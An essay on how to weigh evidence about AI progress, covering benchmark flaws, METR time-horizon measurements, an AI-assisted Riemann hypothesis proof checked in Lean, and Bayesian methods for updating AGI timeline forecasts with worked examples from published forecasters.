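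These two flaws push scores in opposite directions. The audit implies about 82 faulty problems in a set of 500, so a model that fixed every bug correctly could still have lost up to 16 points. A skeptic who saw scores level off in the low eighties might have concluded that progress was slowing, when the cause was faulty tests. A score well above that would be suspicious, because a model can pass a faulty test more easily if it has already seen the expected answer.

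Epoch AI found similar flaws in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Its June 2026 correction addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 43 in the hardest tier, down from an original 50. The best score on that tier was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version. The correction can't account for most of that rise. Even if 42% of the original tier had been impossible to answer correctly, a model that scored 5% overall would have scored less than 9% on the sound problems.

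A flawed benchmark can still be informative if the change in scores is much larger than the error the flaw could cause. A two-point lead on the same benchmark would mean very little. Epoch AI now publishes reviews of other organizations' benchmarks, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes that some common benchmarks have severe issues.

The usual protection against leaks is to keep the questions secret, which is why most of METR's tasks are unpublished. Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised the care that went into the tasks, though Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, rejected the graph METR drew from the results.

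### When models outgrow the scale

METR has had a different problem because the best models solve most of its tasks. To calculate a time horizon, METR records how long people take on each task and fits a curve to the model's results. The curve falls as tasks get longer, and Witkin explains in *Against the METR graph* that the 50% horizon is the task length at which it crosses 50%.

The choice of reliability level makes a large difference. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% reliability and 27 minutes at 80%. METR's curve is logistic, so the logarithm of the odds of success falls by a fixed amount each time the task length doubles. Going from 50% to 80% reliability raises the required odds from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1 and shortens the horizon by a factor of 10.7. On the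 same curve, requiring 95% reliability, or odds of 19 to 1, would shorten it to about two minutes.

Marcus complains that nobody has data at 95% or 99% reliability, the levels that start to matter for many jobs. That is fair, but such data would be hard to produce. If one task in fifty is faulty, no model can reach 99%.

METR's time-horizon estimates for the most capable models have also become very uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's suite had only 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few tasks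 that the model couldn't do, METR had little evidence for an upper limit on its ability.

In June 2026, METR gave three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. All three describe the same model, so the spread comes from the measurement. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours four months earlier. Compared with that, the lowest estimate implies no progress and the highest implies a doubling time of less than a month. METR did not consider these figures robust, and a forecaster who extends a trend through only one of them largely determines the forecast by choosing which one to use.

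METR has responded by adding harder tasks. In January 2026, it moved to an expanded suite and recalculated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models (METR, 2026). Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, which is a reason to trust the longer trend. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the expanded suite "nearly saturated".

The next revision came on 20 November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The November revision includes much longer tasks than before,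 but their human times are estimates. If METR's estimates for the longest tasks are double the true times, the best models' horizons will also be about double what they should be.

METR has also tried a scale with no upper limit, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. It gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimized heavily. People spend very roughly $2,500 for each 1% of improvement on this task. METR then looked for the budget at which a person and a model achieve the same improvement, and found values between $0 and $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise when METR checked them more carefully, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 produced real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. Any result that nobody has repeated could also be noise.

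### Who can confirm the result

In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* in The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The enzymes may be exactly as Anthropic describes them, but forecasters of AI progress need to know what Claude added to the information it received. Outsiders can't judge that without a full record of what the researchers gave it.

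Mathematics allows much stronger checks, but a mathematician's fame doesn't show that a proof is correct. In 2018 Michael Atiyah, who had won both of the field's highest awards, claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis in five pages. Gizmodo's *Mathematicians Skeptical of Supposed Million-Dollar Proof* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called the proof "incorrect, or at best far from complete".

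Alpöge released his proof in November 2026 as 175,187 files of Lean code that anyone could run. Lean checks the steps with a small program called the kernel. But as HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) explains, code can pass this check without proving the Riemann hypothesis. It might state an easier problem or assume something that nobody has proved.

Mathematicians ruled out both within about a day. More than a year earlier, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that Alpöge had proved Mathlib's statement rather than an easier one he had written himself. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compiled all the files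 and found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The kernel itself could contain a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. In their joint statement, the two communities express "full confidence" in the result. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

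The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. This isn't a sign of doubt, because its rules require publication, then a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Claims that Alpöge proved the "generalized" hypothesis may overstate the result, since the verified version covers Dirichlet L-functions and wider versions remain open. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, which should make it easier for people to study.

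These checks establish that the theorem is true, but not how much of the work Claude did, which is what matters most for AI forecasts. The main source on that is Alpöge himself, writing around the time of his employer's stock market debut. He says that he steered the research and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that he did not say which version of Claude he used. But he admits that he doesn't yet understand all of the proof, and he could hardly have supplied arguments that he can't follow. Claude therefore probably did a large part of the mathematics, but the evidence doesn't show that it could have done the whole project alone.

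An earlier result shows why readers should check each claim separately. In August, Anthropic announced a paper by Claude on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, and Scientific American had to explain, in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. Anthropic had already said so in its account of the result, which it described as an unintended by-product of a request to prove the hypothesis. Someone who dismissed the November claim because people had exaggerated the August one would have been wrong.

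The other famous claim of 2026 is less settled. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. A month later, Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, wrote in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that AI "seems" to have solved it but that formal validation could take several years. In late November, Williams described a computer-checked proof that "appears" to have solved the problem. The two accounts are compatible if by "formal validation" Todd meant acceptance by mathematicians.

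A cautious reader can treat the Navier–Stokes result as probable but unconfirmed. Doing so makes little difference, because the Riemann proof already supports much the same conclusion about AI and mathematics. Certainty also varies among the hundreds of further results that OpenAI released in October. Many come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors.

Few claims about AI allow this kind of checking. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's November report on its research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders can't judge that evidence. METR is more independent than a company laboratory, but not fully independent. Its money comes mainly from private philanthropies, but AI companies give it free computing credits, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure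 an AI boom?*

### From test scores to useful work

Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that a computer can mark, and AI companies can train models directly on such tasks, so benchmark results can make a model look more useful than it is. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that language models beat people on a reading comprehension test by 2018, when they were still useless for most tasks.

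Witkin lists several differences that METR acknowledges between its original tasks and ordinary work: a program scores the answers, nobody else is involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have severe consequences. He also objects that METR took its human completion times from a small, biased sample of people. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam adds that an expert in the relevant field may finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's generally skilled programmers.

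A constant gap of that kind would delay a forecast without refuting it. If horizons double every four months, a factor of ten takes about 13 months to make up. A gap that keeps growing would be much worse for the fast-progress forecasters, and Naam argues from data inside OpenAI and Google that it does. (A later section takes up the companies' internal data.)

In its November update, METR tried to measure less tidy work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and said he wasn't surprised by the result. Anyone forecasting fully automated AI research should give this result more weight than another rise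 in the coding horizon, because choosing what to measure is a large part of research.

Code that passes its tests may still not be good enough to use. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was of poor quality or broke conventions. A model that passes 80% of the tests might therefore produce acceptable changes only about 40% of the time.

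Trials with working programmers avoid this problem but create others. In METR's 2025 trial, AI models slowed experienced developers down by 19%, as *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* notes. The results of METR's follow-up with newer tools are hard to interpret. Developers could choose which tasks to bring, and if they held back the ones they least wanted to do without AI, METR would have missed some of the largest gains. Some also ran several agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long each task took.

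According to *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. At the upper figure, programmers were producing fewer than half as many releases per unit of coding activity as before. Testing, approval and deciding what to build may now be slowing releases, or much of the extra code may not have been worth releasing. Either way, a forecaster who used the 180% figure to measure how much faster software is improving would greatly overestimate the speedup.

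### Growth and job losses that haven't appeared

Hanania wants to know how much longer we have to wait for the disruption. A missing effect is evidence against a forecast only if the forecaster expected to see it by now. Todd says that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on economic growth or employment at this stage. In early 2025 he wrote that most of the economy would probably go on "pretty much as normal for a while". Ordinary growth and employment figures for 2026 therefore do little to show whether he or a skeptic who predicted the same thing is right, though they are evidence against anyone who predicted mass unemployment by 2026.

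Large effects would also have been surprising given the size of the industry. Todd estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion in July 2026. Even if all of it were new American output, it would be about 0.3% of the US economy, which is hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations. Mowshowitz reports that shopping by AI agents grew 80-fold in three months from a tiny base. If it started at a millionth of all spending, it would still be less than 0.01% after that growth.

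The absence of a visible effect would be stronger evidence after AI had reached the level of ability that a forecast connects with that effect. Suppose outside evaluators confirm at the end of 2027 that AI can automate all white-collar work. Someone who expects the world to change very soon afterward might give a 20% chance that growth and employment still look ordinary at the end of 2029, while someone who expects slow adoption might give 90%. Ordinary figures would then be four and a half times as probable on the second view. For 2026 the same two people might have said 95% and 99%, so ordinary figures that year hardly distinguish their views. Even in 2029, ordinary figures would be evidence against fast economic change but not against the forecast about ability, which would already have come true.

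AI's effects should also appear in some measures earlier than in others. If AI greatly speeds up programming, the output of software companies should rise long before national income does. The 30% rise in releases is therefore more informative than the absence of a growth boom. If releases were still up by only 30% in 2028, despite much better models and several years for companies to reorganize, that would be strong evidence against forecasts of rapid economic change.

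Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* says that people who regard AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators, while their opponents listen to those who work in the industry. Market indicators have the advantage that somebody has spent money on them, but they favor one side only if the other expected something different. The essay's sponsor, Mechanize, is advertising for software engineers at $300,000 to $400,000 a year, so companies clearly still need engineers. But a forecaster who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would also predict high salaries in 2026, because engineers with good AI tools should be more valuable than ever until then.

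### Failures as evidence

In May 2025, Marcus and Davis dismissed a forecast that within twelve months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest mental tasks longer than an hour. They said the claim failed the "circle the r's in Strawberry" test, a reference to language models' trouble with letters in a word. Models process text as tokens rather than individual letters, so this weakness reveals little about their ability to do longer work. Less than a year later, METR estimated the 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6. Marcus and Davis could still have been right about the forecast, since METR's software tasks are far from the messiest kind. Their better argument was that human working time may not be a good measure of difficulty for a machine.

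A failure that spreads online is a very unusual sample of a model's behavior. Suppose a model makes an absurd mistake in one conversation out of 10,000, and people have 100 million conversations with it a day. That produces 10,000 absurd mistakes every day, and users share the funniest ones. Enthusiasts are just as selective when they post the one attempt that worked. One confirmed success is enough to show that AI can do something at all, but to judge whether it can do it reliably, a reader needs the number of attempts as well as the number of failures.

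Results go out of date quickly. The 19% slowdown, for example, came from a trial of early 2025 models. If METR's horizon doubled every four months, it would have grown about 32-fold in the twenty months since. The trial is still good evidence that strong test scores and slower work can occur together, but it is weak evidence about how much today's tools help.

A prompt can also make a model seem less capable than it is. In an example that Mowshowitz quotes, the journalist Kelsey Piper tests whether models can write detective fiction in the style of the 1920s and 1930s. She gets better prose when she gives a model most of the lead-up to a scene in an obscure novel and asks it to predict what comes next than when she simply asks it to write, though she still doesn't think the results are good. A skeptic who tried only the simple request would have been right that models write such fiction badly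 but would have underestimated how well they can do it. Some failures inside OpenAI may likewise have come from ambiguous or impossible requests, so Naam adjusts his estimate upward.

A model's failure is persuasive evidence if it involves a recent model, a sensible prompt, several attempts and a task that matters for the forecast. METR's finding about AI-designed evaluations comes close to this standard, because METR's staff know the subject well and the task is part of AI research. The finding would be stronger if the judges had also scored evaluations designed by people, without knowing which were which. If human researchers also fail most of the time, zero AI successes in a few attempts would be much weaker evidence against the models.

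### How much each kind of evidence can bear

| Evidence | What it can support | What it can't show by itself |
|---|---|---|
| A machine-checked proof of a statement written beforehand | The theorem is true, and people using AI can now prove results of this kind | How much the human contributed, or whether AI is as good at other work |
| A large gain on a sound, secret benchmark with one harness | Newer models are better at this kind of task | How useful they are in a job |
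| A small lead in a company's own comparison | The two models are probably in the same class | Which one is better |
| A time horizon near the limit of the task suite | The model can do most of the tasks in the suite | The exact horizon, or whether progress sped up in the last few months |
| A company's announcement that outsiders can't check | Something worth investigating has happened | How large the advance is, or how much of it came from AI |
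| A controlled trial with working people | The effect of those tools on those people at that time | The effect of tools released a year later |
| Figures for finished products, such as software releases | How much of the extra work reaches users so far | What AI could do after companies reorganize |
| A widely shared failure or success | The model can behave this way | How often it does |
| Repeated failure by recent models on a relevant task | A real limit at present | How long the limit will last |
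| No visible effect on growth or jobs | A forecast that predicted the effect by now was wrong | Whether a forecast with later dates is wrong |

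## Working out how far a result should move a forecast

A result that passes those checks may justify a large change in a forecast or none at all. Under Bayes's rule, the size of the change depends on how much more likely one side thought the result was than the other did. People tend to go by how impressive the result feels instead.

### Bayes's rule in odds form

Call the hypothesis H and the evidence E, and read the vertical bar as "given". The rule is:

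P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The three fractions are, in order, the posterior odds, the prior odds and the likelihood ratio. The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability, by which P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E), with a matching expression for "not H". Dividing the first expression by the second cancels P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, so a result doesn't move the odds just by being surprising. If a result had one chance in a thousand under both H and "not H", the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

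### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students with six hard problems. In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an AI would win a gold medal there by 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave it 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's probability as over 16%. After emailing Yudkowsky, he treated the second figure as exactly 16%. (Forecasters in a 2022 tournament also gave probabilities for the Olympiad, which the next section scores.)

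In July 2025, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad. Wei said the model worked under the contestants' rules, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet access (quoted in Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). One reader of the original post doubted at first that this met the terms of the bet, but Christiano later confirmed that it did.

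Yudkowsky had given the result a probability of 16% and Christiano 8%, so the likelihood ratio is 16/8, or 2. An observer who trusted them equally beforehand should go from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favor, which raises their trust in him from 50% to 67%. Christiano called this one *bit* of credit, meaning one doubling of the odds. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favor. That is an eighth of a bit and would have raised the observer's trust in him from 50% to 52%.

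After a machine won gold at the Olympiad, the observer still gives a third of their trust to Christiano, who had put the chance at 8%. His share stays that high because Yudkowsky also thought it would probably not happen. Both forecasters do worse when a third forecast is included. One reader who commented on the post gave 30%, based only on an intuition that the problem would turn out easier than most people thought. An observer who had trusted all three equally should now give the commenter more than half of their trust and Christiano about 15%.

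Even a factor of two may be too large. Another commenter argued for something closer to 1.05, which would raise even odds only to 51%, because neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had spent much effort on the question. Christiano mostly agreed. He thought that comparing a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's gave imperfect evidence of whose view of AI is right, which is what observers want to know.

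Christiano also wrote down how gold would change his other forecasts. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap to far more capable AI, from 30% to 50%. These changes imply likelihood ratios of 2 and 2.3. He specified that a silver or bronze medal would change nothing, and that gold in only some of the years, without the hardest problems, would change his forecasts less. The latter happened in 2025. According to *Hurtling through 2026*, the models that reached gold all failed problem 6, typically the hardest. By his rules, his forecast for 2040 should have risen, but to less than 40%.

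The two men looked for a better bet among claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement that would be settled in time. Forecasters with very different long-range views often agree about the next year. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panels to predict the longest time horizon at 80% reliability that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median member of the public said 3 hours, although the two groups are seven years apart on when the horizon will reach eight hours. The actual figure in December will hardly help anyone choose between them.

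### Evidence that fails to appear

Suppose a reader gives fast progress a 30% chance and is waiting for a result by the end of the year, such as an AI-designed evaluation that METR's staff find useful. The reader thinks this result has a 60% chance if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it isn't. Its overall chance is then 0.3 × 0.6 plus 0.7 × 0.2, or 32%.

If the result appears, the likelihood ratio is 3, and the 30% becomes 56%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.4/0.8, or one half, and the 30% becomes 18%. Before the year ends, the reader has a 32% chance of moving to 56% and a 68% chance of moving to 18%. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by their chances, is 30%. Under a rule called *conservation of expected evidence*, the weighted average of all the posteriors a forecaster might reach has to equal the prior. If that average were higher, the forecaster would already have reason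 to raise the prior.

Anyone who would become more confident after seeing a result must therefore become less confident after not seeing it, though the two changes needn't be the same size. Christiano gave an 8% chance to an outcome that would have raised his forecast from 25% to 40%, so without that outcome his forecast should have fallen to about 24%. A forecaster can easily overlook such a small drop, and overlooking several will leave the forecast too high.

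The drop should also begin before the deadline. If the result in the example is equally likely to come at any time of year, the chance of not having seen it by the end of June is 70% under fast progress and 90% otherwise. A reader who hasn't seen it by then should already be down to 25%.

Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone worried about AI say in 2018 that they would accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort". That rule violates conservation of expected evidence, since observations could raise the speaker's worry but never lower it. A skeptic who counts every failed product as evidence against AI and every success as hype makes the same mistake in the other direction.

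### Changes a forecaster can see coming

Carlsmith noticed that many people became much more worried about AI after trying GPT-4, though they could have predicted that such a model was coming. He wrote about the risk of an AI catastrophe, but his argument applies equally well to forecasts of when AI will reach a given milestone.

He first points out that a rational person can sometimes predict the direction of their next change of mind, contrary to a common belief. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to read the result in a newspaper, should be 99% sure of becoming more confident. The small chance of a very large drop in confidence balances the large chance of a small rise.

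A forecaster's current probability limits how likely they should think a large increase is. Suppose someone gives a claim 10% and thinks there is a 60% chance they will one day give it 20% or more. Those cases alone bring the average of their expected future probabilities to at least 12%, when it should equal their current 10%. In general, nobody should think there is more than a 1/*x* chance that their probability for something will ever grow *x* times, so a doubling can have at most a 50% chance. The skeptic in an earlier table, who gives AGI by 2036 a 12% chance, should see at most a 29% chance of ever reaching the 41% that the fast-progress forecaster gives it now. If the skeptic suspects they will reach 41%, their current 12% is too low.

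Carlsmith gives an example of how people end up in this position. A person thinks there is an 80% chance that a future model called GPT-6 will be "scary smart". From a distance, they put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, or 18% overall. Then GPT-6 arrives, they find it scary smart, and they feel that the right number is 50%. If they were always going to react this way, their overall figure should have been 42% from the start.

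He made a similar mistake himself. In 2021 he published a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that AI advanced enough to cause one would exist by then. Together these imply that if such AI existed, he would put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8%. He soon realized that he would be far more frightened than that, and more than doubled his 5% estimate.

Carlsmith accepts that the rule has limits, because some modest rises are both predictable and reasonable. People in a boat might think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them, which gives them an 8% chance of dying. If they know that a sign a mile downstream would announce that there is no waterfall, they should expect to see no sign there and to raise their estimate to 10%. A skeptic about AI danger who expects AGI to arrive can be in the same position.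 But a jump from 8% to 50% when they see no sign would require some further surprise.

Numbers that people make up on the spot don't come with a full set of expectations about the future. Carlsmith imagines someone pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato, who says one in 10⁵⁰ and a moment later one in 10⁴⁰. Taken literally, the first number implies that such a change was almost impossible, but the change only shows that neither number was serious. When an old estimate was bad, he thinks it is better to say "oops" and adopt the right one than to stay near the old number for the sake of consistency. He also doesn't think reactions up close are always more accurate, since a person with a fear of flying shouldn't raise their estimate of a crash because they know they will panic on board.

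### How much a forecast should move in total

A forecaster can appear to obey conservation and still change their mind too often. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) provides a way to measure this. It defines *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and the uncertainty in a probability *p* as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

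If a probability goes from *p* to *q*, and *q* equals *p* on average, then the average of (*q* − *p*)² is the average of *q*² − *p*². The fall in uncertainty is *p* − *p*² − *q* + *q*². Since *p* and *q* cancel on average, its average is also the average of *q*² − *p*², so the average squared change in the probability equals the average fall in uncertainty.

A claim that starts at 30% has an uncertainty of 0.21. By the time everyone knows the answer, the uncertainty is zero, so total movement should average 0.21. These two invented forecasters start from the same place and both turn out to be right:

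| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Answer | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 30% | 40% | 35% | 50% | 70% | 100% | 0.165 |
| Swinging | 30% | 70% | 25% | 65% | 90% | 100% | 0.595 |

The steady forecaster's movement is close to the expected amount, and the other's is nearly three times that amount. This doesn't show that the second forecaster overreacted, because the test is about averages. Someone who stays at 30% until the answer comes will have a movement of 0.49 if it is yes and 0.09 if it is no, without having made a mistake in either case. A rational forecaster can reach 0.595 or more, though with a probability of at most 0.21/0.595, or 35%. To show that somebody habitually overreacts, a critic needs many of their forecasts.

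Moving too little also counts against a forecaster. Suppose a skeptic's probability that AI can do some job rises from 50% to 95% in nine steps of five points. The movement is only 0.0225, while the uncertainty has fallen by about 0.2. After four or five steps in the same direction, the skeptic could have guessed that the forecast would keep rising.

People seem to react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports this pattern in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Someone who follows AI news gets mostly weak evidence, such as a new demonstration or a two-point lead on a benchmark, so they have many chances to overreact.

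### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

Few forecasters publish enough revisions for anyone to examine. The AI Futures Project is an exception, and it gives its reasons. Its *automated coder* is an AI for which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's medians for it moved like this in 2026, before a further revision in November that the worked case takes up:

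| | January | April | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Eli Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |

Before that, both had been moving later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records Kokotajlo's median for AGI moving from 2027 (as of January 2025) to the end of 2029 (August 2025) and then to December 2030 (January 2026). The April revision then moved it about a year and a half earlier.

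The movement test uses probabilities, so converting these medians involves some guesswork. Take the claim that AGI arrives by the end of 2029. Kokotajlo's probabilities, in order, were very roughly 70%, 50%, 42% and 54%. The 50% is from August 2025, when his median was the end of 2029, and the others are estimated from his other three medians. The movement is about 0.06. His uncertainty should have fallen by a similar amount, but it rose by about 0.04. This is a sign of swinging, though three revisions are far too few to establish it.

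Adding other forecasters helps less than one would hope. FutureSearch found that, of the forecasters it tracked, only Benjamin Todd moved his AGI forecast earlier over the course of 2025, while everyone who revised between January and April 2026 did so. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes a video on why experts' timelines had lengthened that was out of date by the time its host published it. These people were reacting to the same models and to one another. Kokotajlo's revision of August 2025 followed a conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, and Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) then concluded that fully automating AI research before 2028 would now probably require a trend-breaking breakthrough.

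In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead gave four main reasons for moving their forecasts earlier. They switched to METR's newer task suite and added recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6. They shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland), partly because the recent models had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

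Kokotajlo's forecast counted Opus 4.6 as a new data point, as a reason to expect a faster trend and as a reason to lower the required time horizon. The first two overlap heavily. The third could be separate evidence if the model was more useful in practice than its time horizon would suggest, judging by other models. A reader can test this by asking what Kokotajlo would have done if a model with the same horizon had struck him as clumsy. Lowering the requirement was a fair update if he would have raised it from three years to about five in that case. If he would have left it at three, his impressions of models could only move his forecast earlier.

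Since he published the change, anyone who distrusts it can remove it from the forecast. A factor of three is about 1.6 doublings, which at his new doubling time accounts for six of the roughly eighteen months in the total revision. The effect is probably smaller in his own model, which allows the doublings to speed up. A reader who rejects only this step would expect the automated coder around the end of 2028, still well before his January date.

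In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other extrapolates *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In the simple version of the uplift method, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

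Kokotajlo became slightly more confident when time horizons, uplift and revenue "independently" gave basically the same date. The three are less independent than he suggests, because better coding models raise them all at once and the same people chose the inputs for each. The choice of inputs can also move the date by years. METR's trial suggested an uplift as low as 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, while Anthropic's staff survey averaged 4. With everything else unchanged, the lower figure gives spring 2030 and the higher one gives September 2027. In a footnote to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the three forecasters admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw the simple model's results before he set his own uplift figures.

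Part of the change between April and August may also come from a new definition. In August, the group decided that its forecasts would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdowns. Before then, some members had assumed this and others had not thought about it much. Leaving out slowdowns makes a forecast earlier even if nothing else has changed.

Kokotajlo's August forecast gives only a 10% chance that the automated coder arrives after April 2030, down from close to 50% in January. By Carlsmith's rule, he should see at most a 20% chance of that estimate ever returning to 50%.

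### Dates that moved later while benchmarks rose

The Metaculus medians also seem to have gone the wrong way for a while. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the median for the easier question, on weakly general AI, once stood at January 2026, about 25 years earlier than in early 2020. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and later copies of the platform's question list show where it went from there:

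| Date of copy | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast for the easier question shifted to a date sixteen months later, while the best models' benchmark scores kept rising. Most of this shift may reflect conservation of expected evidence rather than forecasters ignoring the evidence.

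In August 2025, the Metaculus crowd gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI would arrive by 9 January 2026, 50% by April 2027 and 75% by June 2030. If we spread the probability evenly between those dates, about 36% of it fell before late July 2026, and the event still hadn't happened by then. The remaining 64% has its midpoint in July 2029, so forecasters who had learned only that the event hadn't happened should have moved their median to about that date. The crowd's actual median was August 2028, nearly a year earlier, so on this rough calculation it did treat the benchmark results as a reason to expect weakly general AI sooner. The results didn't fully offset the time that had passed, and the median still ended up 16 months later than it had been in August 2025.

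The same reasoning explains why the forecast for the harder question moved in the opposite direction. In October 2025, Metaculus put the lower quartile for that question at October 2028, which left very little probability on dates before the following July. Reaching July without the event therefore did little to push the forecast later, and good news could move it earlier.

The easier question also allows a movement test without guesswork. The probability of weakly general AI by January 2026 was 50% when The Decoder wrote about it and 25% in August 2025, and it fell to zero when the date passed. The total movement was 0.125, half the 0.25 by which uncertainty fell, so the published points show no sign of overreaction. The test misses any swings between those points. A crowd's median can also change because different people are answering, which neither calculation allows for.

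### Counting evidence twice, or only when it helps

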